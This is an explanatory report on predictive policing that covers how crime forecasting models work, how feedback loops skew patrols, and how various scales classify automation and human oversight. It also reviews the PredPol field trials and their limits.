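# Autonomy, Human Review and Accountability in Predictive Policing

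## What predictive policing systems do and where people enter the process

Predictive policing is the use of data analysis to forecast where crime is likely, or who is likely to commit it or suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. Most of the data come from police records of calls from the public, reported crimes, arrests and stops. Software looks for patterns in these records and uses them to produce a map, a list or an alert. The US Department of Justice explains in its December 2024 report on artificial intelligence and criminal justice that the models estimate a likelihood of crime and do not predict that any specific crime will occur.

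The term "predictive policing" is contested. Robinson and Koepke called it a marketing term and preferred "forecasting" in *Stuck in a Pattern* (2016), a survey of American vendors and police forces. Police agencies often avoid the term, even for tools that fit the usual definitions, and speak of "automated", "dynamic" or "data-driven" approaches, according to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), the summary of a workshop for police, researchers and critics. Counting predictive policing programmes by name will therefore miss some.

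Place-based predictive policing systems forecast crime for small areas and periods of time. PredPol, long the best-known commercial product, marked squares measuring 500 by 500 feet (about 150 metres a side) on a map for each shift and type of crime. Person-based systems score or rank individuals by their estimated risk of offending or being harmed. The resulting number or category is called a risk score. Chicago's police ranked residents by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as gunman or victim. Spain's interior ministry uses VioGén to assess the risk of gender-based violence.

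Flags are automatic alerts that mark a person, vehicle or address for police attention. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) describes officer safety alerts that vendors build into dispatch and records software. Licence plate readers check passing cars against police databases, and many of the matches rest on a recorded fact, such as a theft report, not a forecast. Other flags rest on an estimate. A product called Beware gave any person, area or address a green, yellow or red threat level, based partly on data from commercial brokers. In September 2026 Techdirt relayed a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull drivers over without suspecting them of any specific crime.

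### One burglary forecast, step by step

In 2013 the research organisation RAND published a guide that became the standard text on predictive policing. The Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs summarises the guide's core as a four-step cycle: collect data, analyse them, conduct police operations, and assess how the operations went. Government Technology noted that the software performs only one of these steps. Dividing the process into six steps instead of four makes it easier to see where a person can intervene. The following case is invented.

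The first step is recording the crime. On a Monday evening, a resident of Alder Street finds the back door forced and calls the police. A call-taker logs a burglary, and a patrol officer writes the report. The resident was out from eight until six, so the officer has to enter a ten-hour range or guess a time. People do all of this work without thinking about a forecast, and any of them can make or correct an error.

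Step two is running the model. Overnight the software recalculates the risk for every square in town. One common type of model treats burglaries like earthquakes, where one event raises the chance of another nearby for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give PredPol's version as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ is the expected number of crimes per day in a square, μ is the square's background rate, and tᵢ is the time of each earlier crime there. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Suppose Alder Street's square normally has 0.005 burglaries a day, or about two a year, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1. One day after the break-in, λ is 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.023. The risk has more than quadrupled, but the chance of a burglary there that day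 is still only about one in 43.

Nobody normally watches this calculation. The developer made the important choices earlier, when selecting the data and the form of the equation. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, gave an example in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). One algorithm predicted victimisation more accurately when race was among its inputs. Its designers left that input off by default, and Ratcliffe knew of nobody who had switched it on. A police analyst may not be able to see such settings. Robinson and Koepke found that vendors often kept their methods secret even from the police departments using their systems.

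In step three, the software ranks the squares and marks the top twenty for Tuesday's day shift, because the town has cars for twenty. Alder Street comes ninth. A crime analyst could remove it from the list, for example because detectives arrested the burglar on Monday night and the model has no field for that. But by 2016 vendors were offering to send the squares straight to officers' phones and tablets, which means they can reach the patrol without anyone checking them first.

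Step four is choosing a response. At the morning briefing, a sergeant can send a marked or unmarked car, have someone advise residents about locks, or do nothing. According to the Department of Justice, existing tools neither recommend nor evaluate responses. But at least one earlier product, a "patrol management system" described by the National Academies, forecast areas of risk and also suggested what police might do there. With a tool like that, the sergeant starts from a proposal and has to find a reason to depart from it. In this example, the sergeant sends a marked car for two short visits.

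Step five is the encounter with the public. At two o'clock the officer in the car sees a man with a backpack walking between the houses. The forecast contains nothing about him. The officer decides whether to greet, question or stop him, and under US law a stop-and-frisk requires reasonable suspicion that this particular person is involved in crime. At the National Academies workshop, Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, called this passage from machine to officer the "handoff problem". An officer might, for instance, focus on an area because several forecasts have named it, although the designers didn't intend a single forecast to be used that way. Some software also reported how long officers spent in the marked squares, which may give an officer a reason to stay against their own judgement.

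Suppose the officer stops the man, finds no burglary tools but a small quantity of drugs, and arrests him. Step six is recording the result. The officer files a report with Alder Street as the location, and that night the software imports it with the rest of the day's records. The import is normally automatic. The arrest doesn't affect the square's predicted risk if the model counts only burglaries, but if it counts every incident, the risk goes up again because of an arrest that would not have happened if the software had not sent a car there. Robinson and Koepke found that the systems did not appear to track details of enforcement, so an analyst would have little information for separating such records from the others.

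People are involved when the data are created and when police act on the predictions. The data import and the calculation usually run unattended, and often the delivery of the predictions does too. The officer on the street knows the least about the calculation. A developer's mistake can affect every square on the map every night, whereas an officer's mistake affects one encounter, at least until it enters the data.

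### Terms for the human part

People may have a great deal to decide or almost nothing, depending on how a police department uses the same forecast. The usual terms for these levels of human involvement are below, each with a police example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The system only informs; a person makes the decision and carries it out | A sergeant looks at the burglary map and assigns cars as they see fit |
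| Human in the loop | Nothing happens until a person chooses to act on or approve the output | No square reaches a patrol car until an analyst approves it |
| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it | Dispatch software sends cars to squares, and a supervisor can cancel the order |
| Fully automated | The system decides and acts with no person involved at the time | Software attaches a warning to an address and shows it to the next crew |
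| Override | A person's decision to change or reject the output | An analyst deletes Alder Street because the burglar is in custody |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | An officer trusts a red threat level and never opens the report behind it |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases in which the prediction was right | Police visit 200 squares and a burglary occurs in one: 0.5 per cent |

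Usage of these terms varies. Warren and colleagues use "human in the loop" both for systems that only advise and for those where the rules require human approval, and other scales divide the range more finely. The terms describe autonomy on paper, meaning what the rules say a person decides. Autonomy in practice is how far the output determines what happens. If the sergeant sends cars to the top twenty squares every morning without reviewing them, the map is almost a deployment order in practice, even though it is decision support on paper.

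To judge whether a forecast adds anything, an analyst has to know both its precision and how often crime occurs in squares that the software did not mark. Warren and colleagues report that the forecasts PredPol's successor, Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, had a success rate below 0.5 per cent, so officers who expect a crime in a marked square will nearly always be wrong. But burglary in any one small square on any one day is rare, and in the Alder Street example even a perfect estimate of the risk would have a precision of only 2.3 per cent.

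### How police activity shapes later forecasts

The Department of Justice says that perhaps the most frequent criticism of predictive policing concerns the link from step six back to step one. Software sends officers to places with many past records, the officers record more crime there, and the new records then justify more patrols.

Ensign and colleagues used a deliberately simple model to prove how strongly crime records can skew patrols. One officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. An urn holds a red ball for each incident on file in area A and a black ball for each in area B. The colour of a ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes, and each crime the officer discovers adds another ball of that colour. Ideally, patrols would end up in proportion to crime. But if the two areas have identical crime rates, each area's long-run share of patrols settles at a random value,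 not necessarily half. The odds of each value depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, which represent the historical records. If the crime rates are 10 per cent in area A and 11 per cent in area B, practically all patrols end up in area B, although a proportionate split would be about 48 to 52.

That result assumes that police learn of crime only by finding it. Residents also report crime, wherever the officer happens to be, and their reports weaken the loop. With both sources in the data, area A's long-run share of patrols becomes

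x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

where s is A's share of reported crime and κ is the weight of reported crime in both areas divided by the weighted gap in discovered crime between them. The formula shows how much the mix matters. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent and equal weight on reports and discoveries, A gets 46 per cent of patrols, close to the proper 48. If reports carry a tenth of the weight, A gets 38 per cent, and if they carry a hundredth, 9 per cent. A wider gap in crime makes the distortion worse: with rates of 10 and 30 per cent and equal weights, A gets 18 per cent where it should get 25.

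The loop should therefore be strongest for offences that police mostly find by looking, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary, which victims report. In the best-known demonstration, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol's algorithm on drug crime in Oakland in 2016, and it repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods, mostly Black ones. How far this result applies to real deployments depends on the data they use. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told the National Academies workshop that the earthquake-inspired tool used calls and crime reports but no arrest data.

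Data that leave out arrests are still not neutral, because they depend on which crimes people report. In 2022, Americans reported only 41.5 per cent of violent crimes and 31.8 per cent of property crimes to police, according to the Justice Department. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hot spots in districts where people report less, whatever the true level of crime.

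A simulation of 300 days in Baltimore compared predictive models with hot spots policing, in which police concentrate on areas with high past crime. Both produced feedback loops. The predictive models were fairer and more accurate over the period, but their bias grew faster, so they could do worse over a longer one. In some versions of the simulation, the excess patrols went to White neighbourhoods. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the city and its records, and replacing the software with a simpler map would not remove the feedback loop.

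There is less evidence from real patrols. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, researchers found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when human analysts chose the patrol areas and days when an algorithm did. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where patrols concentrate after an algorithm has been in use for a long time. Because the trial compared the algorithm with the analysts, it also would not have revealed any bias that both shared.

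Person-based systems can also create feedback loops. Operation LASER, a Los Angeles programme, gave people five points for certain offences or affiliations and one point for each police contact. Officers sought out people with high scores, and each new contact could add another point.

### From hot spot maps to general police software

Police forecast crime long before they had algorithms. When Ratcliffe joined the police some forty years ago, sergeants sent extra officers wherever they thought crime was likely, and he argues that software should be compared with this practice. A trial of hot spots policing in Minneapolis, published in 1995, found less crime in the patrolled areas, and by 2008 about nine in ten US agencies used some form of the method. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, funded seven agencies to develop predictive models. PredPol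 grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. Robinson and Koepke found that at least 20 of the 50 largest US forces had used a predictive system by 2016.

Several early adopters then withdrew, according to a July 2026 account by the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Los Angeles shut down LASER in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020, after its inspector general found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime. Chicago retired its list in 2019. Santa Cruz, the California city where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in 2020. In Florida, the Pasco County sheriff's office agreed in a 2024 settlement to end a programme that had repeatedly sent deputies to visit people an algorithm had flagged.

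SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over Geolitica's clients and continued to offer forecasting as part of a wider suite of products, while the sales language shifted to "data fusion" and "real-time intelligence". At the National Academies workshop, Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, said he expected predictive tools would soon come "baked in" to the case management programs that officers use every day, whether or not their department had chosen to buy a forecast.

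## How systems are classified by autonomy

Once crime forecasting becomes one feature of a records or dispatch program, buyers can no longer tell from the product's name how much the software does without a person. Researchers and public bodies have built scales for this, which sort systems into levels from tools that only inform to machines that act alone. Some scales come from research on machine operators, some from the study of harm involving AI, and one from criminal justice. They use the same few words and numbers for different things, so "low" or "level 3" means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from.

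### Ten levels and four stages

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the most influential scale, which has ten levels, in 1978. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworked it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
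| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and does everything |

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. In the Alder Street burglary example, the overnight import and the calculation run close to level 10, because nobody watches them. Choosing where to patrol is at level 3, because the software narrows the whole town to twenty squares. Driving there is at level 1. A vendor who quoted only the level for driving would describe that stage correctly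 but leave out how automated the forecast is.

*A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020), written for managers and lawyers, uses five levels of autonomy. At level 1 the machine offers options and a person decides. At level 2 it acts once a person approves, and at level 3 it acts unless a person vetoes. At level 4 it acts and then informs a person, and at level 5 it acts without informing anyone.

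One classification separates automation, meaning who does what, from technical autonomy, meaning how independent and hard to trace the machine is while it does its part. Four criteria determine the level of technical autonomy. At level 1, the system is deterministic. Users can trace how it gets from input to output, the same input always gives the same output, and the system cannot learn from experience or take in data beyond its original input. The level rises to 2 when users cannot trace the steps, to 3 when the same input can give different outputs, to 4 when the system can learn, and to 5 when it can also take in new data, for instance from other systems.

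A forecasting tool can score low on automation and high on technical autonomy. PredPol's published equation always calculates the same risk from the same records, so it is at level 1 of technical autonomy when its settings are known. If the vendor hides the settings, the software moves to level 2, although its calculations and the sergeant's job stay the same. If the software re-estimates its settings from each week's crimes, it arguably reaches level 4. In all three cases, the map can remain purely advisory. Simmler and Frischknecht link both measures to accountability because more automation leaves people with less control, and more technical autonomy makes the machine's part harder to explain. A police force can therefore leave every decision to people and still be unable to explain the forecast it acted on.

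### The two scales of the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm or near harm involving AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote two editions of a classification for it. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) date the first edition to 2021 and count 100 annotations made with it. Both editions have three levels of autonomy, listed here from most to least autonomous.

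| First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|
| High: no human takes part in carrying out the action | Level 1: the system operates independently, with no simultaneous human oversight |
| Medium: the system generates a decision and a human oversees the resulting action | Level 2: the system operates independently, but a human actively observes it and can override it in real time |
| Low: the system generates decision-support output, and a human makes the decision and carries it out | Level 3: the system provides inputs and suggested decisions or actions to a human, who actively chooses to proceed |

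In the second edition, a higher number means less autonomy, the reverse of the ten-level scale and of Simmler and Frischknecht's. The wording also changed. In the first edition, a system can be rated "medium" if a person only oversees an action, whereas the definition of level 2 in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* requires someone who is watching at the time and able to step in. A supervisor who reads a log of automatic dispatches the next morning might meet the first definition but not the second.

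Annotators using the first edition rated autonomy as medium in 36 incidents, high in 31 and low in 14, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. They marked it "Unclear/unknown" in another ten, including PredPol's. The PredPol entry, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 54*, has no autonomy level from the second edition either.

"Unclear" may be the most accurate autonomy classification for PredPol. Officers decide where to go and what to do, which suggests low autonomy, but the entry covers a product that many police forces used in different ways, and it relies on 17 press reports. It lists Oakland's police among those who deployed the system, while one of the attached reports explains why they turned predictive policing down. Another, from 2021, estimates that software had potentially directed patrol decisions affecting more than one in 33 US residents. It is hard to tell from such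 reports whether a sergeant assessed the map or just passed it on.

The AI Incident Database gives no autonomy level for Pasco County's programme (*Incident 195*) or Chicago's list of residents (*Incident 433*). CSET applied the second edition of its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then ended the work.

The Pasco and Chicago entries do carry machine-assigned labels from a different taxonomy, named after MIT. Pasco is labelled "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", with AI as the main cause and the outcome as intentional. These labels get the case badly wrong. The programme ran on what Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, calls a "crude computer algorithm", and deputies went to people's homes. Wilson writes for the Institute for Justice, which sued the sheriff on residents' behalf, and reports that the sheriff admitted repeated constitutional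 violations when settling the case. Naming the software as the cause draws attention away from the officials who chose the policy and carried it out.

### The OECD and Toronto

The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems includes "action autonomy", which the consultation version (OECD, 2021) divides into four levels: none, also called human support; low, or human in the loop; medium, or human on the loop; and high, or human out of the loop. The lowest level separates purely advisory tools from tools that act once a person approves. CSET's second edition puts both in level 3.

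One of the framework's worked examples is a credit score, which, like a police risk score, uses past behaviour to forecast what a person will do and gives the person no way to opt out. The OECD (2022) rates its action autonomy "medium (human on-the-loop)". That fits a bank whose software grants or refuses loans while an employee monitors it. If the employee used the score to make the decision instead, the same software would have no action autonomy, so the rating depends on how the bank uses the score as well as on the software.

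The Toronto Police Services Board's AI policy instead sorts tools into risk tiers, and human involvement is only one of the factors that determine the tier. The tier can guide purchasing decisions, but it doesn't indicate how much a tool does by itself.

### The RAND taxonomy for criminal justice

Warren and colleagues built their taxonomy at RAND for the Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, and published it in May 2026. It sorts tools by what they do in the justice system and gives each an automation tag:

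- **Fully Automated** systems make and execute decisions with no human involvement.
- **Human Review Required** means that a person must review and approve before any action.
- **Decision Support Only** systems offer analysis, predictions or recommendations, and people keep full responsibility for the decision and the action.

No tag exists for human on the loop, so a system that acts unless someone stops it falls between Fully Automated and Human Review Required. A separate tag rates equity risk: the likelihood that a tool's design, data and setting will lead to unequal effects on different groups. These are the tags for the police tools closest to forecasting:

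| Tool | Automation | Equity risk |
|---|---|---|
| Crime forecasting and predictive policing | Decision Support Only | High |
| Hotspot identification | Decision Support Only | High |
| Patrol deployment optimisation | Decision Support Only | High |
| Violence risk assessment | Human Review Required | High |
| Radicalisation risk | Human Review Required | High |
| Officer safety alerts | Decision Support Only | Medium |
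| Licence plate readers | Fully Automated | Medium |
| Anomaly detection | Fully Automated or Human Review Required | Medium |

All five kinds of individual risk assessment in the taxonomy, including the prediction of reoffending and of missed court dates, are tagged Human Review Required. Yet Warren and colleagues describe these tools as generally advisory, with people keeping the formal authority to decide, which is close to their own definition of Decision Support Only. The taxonomy doesn't state the reason for the tag, but it may be that a score about a named person usually leads to a formal decision that someone must sign, while a hot spot map may not.

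Officer safety alerts and licence plate matches are also tagged differently, although both reach a patrol car without anyone checking them and leave the officer to decide what to do. The safety alert is tagged Decision Support Only, which seems to describe the officer's decision. The plate reader is tagged Fully Automated, which seems to describe the reading and matching.

A tool's equity risk is also only weakly related to its level of automation. Eighteen tools in the taxonomy are classified solely as Fully Automated, including court reminders, transcription and scheduling, and none has a high equity risk. Of the tools classified solely as Decision Support Only, just three have a high equity risk, and all three are used to decide where to send police. A regulator who examined only the most automated tools would therefore miss advisory patrol maps, which Warren and colleagues consider more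 likely to have unequal effects.

### Three police tools on every scale

Three invented tools make the scales easier to compare. The first is the Alder Street patrol map. The software marks twenty squares, and a sergeant decides whether to send cars. The second is a domestic violence score. An officer answers questions about a reported assault, the software proposes one risk level, and when the officer confirms it, the software opens the protection plan for that level. The third is a vehicle flag. A camera reads a number plate, software matches it to a police list and alerts the nearest patrol car, and the officer in the car decides whether to stop the vehicle.

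The RAND row gives the published tags for tools of each kind. The other rows apply each scale's definitions to the three cases.

| Scale | Patrol map | Domestic violence score | Vehicle flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels (choice of action) | 3 | 5 | 7 for the alert, 4 for the stop |
| Five levels of automation | 1 | 2 | 4 for the alert, 1 for the stop |
| Five levels of technical autonomy | 2 if the settings are secret, 4 if the software learns | 2 if the weights are secret | 1 for the match with the list |
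| CSET, first edition | Low | Low or medium | High for the alert, low for the stop |
| CSET, second edition (1 is the most autonomous) | 3 | 3 | 1 for the alert, 3 for the stop |
| OECD action autonomy | None | Low | High for the alert, none for the stop |
| RAND taxonomy | Decision Support Only | Human Review Required | Fully Automated |

The scales all classify the patrol map as software that advises while a person decides, but their labels differ and are easy to misread. The map is at level 3 on both the ten-level scale and CSET's three-level scale. This match is a coincidence, because a higher number means more autonomy on the ten-level scale and less on CSET's.

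The scales give different results for the domestic violence score. Four of them distinguish a tool that waits for approval from one that only informs. CSET's second edition doesn't, so it puts the score and the map at the same level, even though confirming the score starts a protection plan and looking at the map triggers no action. On CSET's first edition, the level depends on whether the officer who clicks "confirm" is making a decision or overseeing the software's decision. An analyst who followed the OECD's credit score example instead of its definitions could rate the domestic violence score as medium.

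How the vehicle flag is classified depends on which task the analyst considers. Simmler and Frischknecht warn that any single task a machine takes over looks fully automated on its own, so they recommend that analysts look at the lasting function that people and machine fulfil together. If that function is finding and stopping wanted cars, the officer still makes the decision that matters most to the driver, but if it is choosing which drivers an officer will look at, the software decides alone. Both descriptions are accurate, and a vendor, a defence lawyer and a police chief would probably not all choose the same one.

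The scales diverge again when a police force changes how it uses a tool. Suppose dispatch software starts sending cars to the twenty squares automatically unless the sergeant cancels the order. The map is the same, but patrol deployment has moved to level 6 on the ten-level scale, level 3 on Simmler and Frischknecht's five-level scale, level 2 on CSET's and medium on the OECD's. RAND's tag for patrol deployment optimisation is still Decision Support Only, because it describes the usual kind of tool and not one force's settings. A buyer who relies on that tag would not see that the sergeant no longer decides where to send cars and can only cancel the software's orders.

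### Authority on paper and influence in practice

Even a correct label mostly records how autonomous a system is on paper, which may differ from how autonomous it is in practice. Warren and colleagues make this point about their own taxonomy. They call the outputs of individual risk tools "nominally advisory" but add that these outputs often shape real judgements and outcomes. An appendix states that users treat the outputs of violence risk assessments "as authoritative". The same tools are tagged Human Review Required, meaning that a person must approve their results, even though people tend to accept them.

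Another appendix contains something closer to a scale of autonomy in practice, with four degrees of human oversight: advisory use only, a human in the loop with meaningful discretion, formal review with constrained discretion, and de facto automated decision-making. A risk score that a supervisor may change only with written reasons and a superior's consent would fall into a different category from one that a supervisor can simply set aside. But Warren and colleagues don't publish a grade on this list for each tool. They base their equity ratings on five other factors, such as how high the stakes are and how easily people can detect errors, and assume human oversight unless stated otherwise. That assumption is convenient for a general catalogue, but a particular police force would have to prove that such oversight exists.

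To grade actual oversight, an evaluator would need evidence from each place where police use a tool, such as how often Spanish officers keep the risk level that VioGén proposes. The evaluator would also need to know whether the reviewer sees the underlying data and has time to read it. A new manager or a busy month can change these facts even when the software and its label stay the same.

CSET's second edition comes closer to practice than the others because it classifies how autonomously the technology operated at the time of the incident. Level 3 applies only if a person "actively chooses" to follow the system. An officer who confirms every score without reading it arguably doesn't meet that condition. Evidence is again hard to find, because press reports seldom describe how carefully someone read a screen.

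Researchers who study human operators have similar doubts about levels of automation in general. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions from these models can conflict with what happens in real workplaces. They want researchers to study real operating environments instead of relying on artificial experiments. For policing, this means that knowing a tool's level of automation does not replace observing how officers use it.

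### The case for simple labels

Labels are still useful because a city council with forty software contracts cannot study the daily use of every product, and a regulator needs some way to decide which ones to examine first. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, defends short frameworks on these grounds. More categories would capture more of what matters, but they would also make a framework harder to use, require technical details that vendors often keep secret, and make systems harder to compare. If vendors would not complete a detailed assessment, requiring a crude label from all of them may help buyers more.

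That defence assumes that people can apply the labels correctly, which Aiken tested in a survey experiment. In it, 361 members of the US public read short descriptions of real AI systems and classified them with one of four frameworks, producing 1,831 classifications. Aiken counted a result as consistent when at least 65 per cent of respondents chose the same level, and as accurate when that level matched the experts' choice.

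Respondents judged a system's impact fairly well and its autonomy badly. The best of the three short frameworks rated autonomy as "action", "decision" or "perception" instead of high, medium or low, according to what the system does without a person. Even so, respondents agreed on the autonomy of only two of eight systems, compared with five of eight for impact. The average respondent rated autonomy correctly 48 per cent of the time and impact 73 per cent. With a version of the OECD's framework, respondents did not reach the experts' answer on autonomy for any of the seven systems. For a program that predicts drug interactions, 76 per cent agreed that autonomy was medium, but the experts had rated it low.

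Aiken concludes that descriptive labels work better than high, medium and low. The experiment only partly supports this, because the frameworks also differed in the length of their definitions and the number of levels, and either difference could explain some of the improvement. People also made fewer consistent and accurate classifications when they had no summary table of the definitions. None of the systems in the main comparison was a predictive policing tool, and only 11 government officials replied to a separate survey, too few for Aiken to report their results. The experts also disagreed in some cases. The findings are therefore a reason for caution about labels based on a short product description, but they do not measure how well a trained police buyer would classify systems.

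The descriptive labels don't resolve the disagreement over vehicle flags either. "Perception", the lowest level in that framework, covers systems that flag information for a person to evaluate and act on. A number plate alert fits that description well, but RAND tags plate readers as Fully Automated.

A buyer can avoid much of this confusion by stating which step the label describes. "The software sends alerts without review, and an officer decides on each stop" cannot be misread in the way that "level 1" can. Considering impact alongside autonomy also helps. Aiken gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It has high autonomy but almost no impact beyond the game, so it needs little regulation. An advisory patrol map has little autonomy but could affect everyone who lives in the marked squares.

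Police forces can also use autonomy labels to set requirements before they buy a system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from a system's capability. The paper concerns AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, and Warren and colleagues knew of no criminal justice tool that claimed to be one. But the argument also applies to simpler software. The same forecasting model can send its squares straight to patrol cars or hold them until an analyst approves them. A contract can require that approval and a log of each approved or rejected square, which gives an auditor records to check that the phrase "human in the loop" alone does not provide.

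## Crime forecasts for places and who checks them

The software can run without human approval, but a contract can require an analyst to approve each forecast before it reaches a patrol car. In Los Angeles, patrol commanders printed the forecast map and handed it out. A Swiss police force had an operator review every alert before it was used. In the Netherlands, intelligence officers ended up replacing the predictions with their own judgement. Patrol officers are a further check because they may doubt a forecast or spend their time elsewhere.

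### How PredPol's model ranks the map

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, described the model behind PredPol and tested it on real patrols. They divided each police area into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and gave every box its own expected rate of crime:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢₙ))

This is the equation from the Alder Street example, with n added to identify the box. λₙ(t) is again the expected number of crimes per day. Each box has its own long-run rate, μₙ, and its own earlier crimes, at times tᵢₙ, but θ (the number of further crimes one crime sets off) and ω (how quickly the effect fades) are the same for every box.

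Three invented boxes show how the ranking works, again with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1. Mill Lane has a long-run rate of 0.010 burglaries a day and had burglaries one, three and ten days ago. Its expected rate today is 0.010 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (e^(−0.1) + e^(−0.3) + e^(−1)), or about 0.050.

| Box | Long-run rate | Recent burglaries | Rate today | Rate after 14 more days without a burglary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
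| Mill Lane | 0.010 | 1, 3 and 10 days ago | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Station Road | 0.030 | None | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Alder Street | 0.005 | 1 day ago | 0.023 | 0.009 |

Mill Lane ranks first today because of its recent burglaries. After two weeks with no burglaries on either street, Station Road ranks first because its long-run rate is higher.

The software estimates these settings itself from the past 365 days of crime, starting with a guess and improving it in rounds. In each round it calculates how likely each crime is to have been part of the background rate and how likely it is to have been set off by an earlier crime in the same box. If another burglary happened in Mill Lane today, the background would account for 0.010 out of 0.050, or 20 per cent, and the three earlier burglaries would share the other 80 per cent. The software then recalculates θ, ω and the long-run rates from these shares,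 and repeats until the numbers settle. In the trials it did this every day, so by Simmler and Frischknecht's criteria it was a system that learns.

People still made choices that affected every map. Mohler and colleagues set the size of the boxes to match a city block in Foothill, a Los Angeles police division, and used the same size in all the other areas, including parts of Kent in England. They acknowledge that they chose the 365-day window subjectively. They also left police patrols out of the model, so a week without burglaries has the same effect on the forecast whether the street was safe or a patrol car scared burglars off.

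The police records system sent new crime reports to the software every hour. At 4 a.m. the software ranked the boxes and put the top twenty for each shift on an online map. Before the shift, patrol commanders printed the map with a list of the nearest cross streets and gave it to their officers. Mohler and colleagues describe no step at which anyone had to approve a box. Officers were to "get in the box" when they had time and could decide for themselves what to do there.

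### The algorithm against crime analysts

In these trials, analysts competed with the algorithm instead of checking it. Each day the analyst and the software chose the same number of boxes for the same shifts. Kent's analyst spent three to four hours a day placing 80 boxes, mostly by looking at where known prolific offenders and their associates lived, worked and spent time. The three Los Angeles analysts each spent one and a half to two hours and mainly followed clusters of recent crimes.

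The first test measured accuracy without any effect from patrols. In Kent, officers received no predictions during the 58 test days. In Southwest, a division of Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues scored each method only on days when officers were using the other method's map. The table shows what share of the targeted crimes, such as burglary and car theft, happened inside the boxes.

| Area | Algorithm | Analyst | Random boxes |
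|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm did better than the analysts in all three areas, but the analysts were a fairly weak benchmark, since none of them did significantly better than a map that counted the past seven days of crimes. These percentages also differ from precision, which was roughly 1 per cent in Southwest. The algorithm placed about 4,700 boxes there over 117 days, and 46 crimes happened in them.

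The algorithm's map also changed much less than the analysts' maps. In Southwest, 97 per cent of its boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62 per cent were still there a month later. For the analyst's boxes, the figures were 27 and 3 per cent. An officer who followed the algorithm would therefore have returned to many of the same streets for weeks, although the trial was meant to test a method that follows changing hot spots.

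The second test measured crime. On 510 days across three Los Angeles divisions, officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and neither commanders nor officers knew there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols in the algorithm's boxes prevented 4.3 crimes per division per week at average patrol levels, a reduction of 7.4 per cent. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

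The trial did not establish that the algorithm's map prevented more crime than the analysts' map. Per 1,000 minutes of patrol, the estimated reduction was 0.98 crimes with the algorithm (standard error 0.43) and 0.47 with the analysts (standard error 0.51). The difference is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67. The estimates also come from comparing days with more and less patrol time, which nobody randomly assigned. Officers visited the boxes when they had time to spare, and they probably had less of it on days with a lot of crime, so patrols could look effective even if they prevented nothing.

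Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol, including two who had founded it. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial. A police force deciding whether to buy the product would have good reason to want an independent test, although these ties don't make the results wrong.

### Analysts who review the forecasts

For *Criminal Futures*, Egbert and Leese (2021) spent three years using interviews and observation to study how police in Germany and Switzerland used predictive software. One of the products was PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System), which estimates where a burglary is likely to lead to others nearby.

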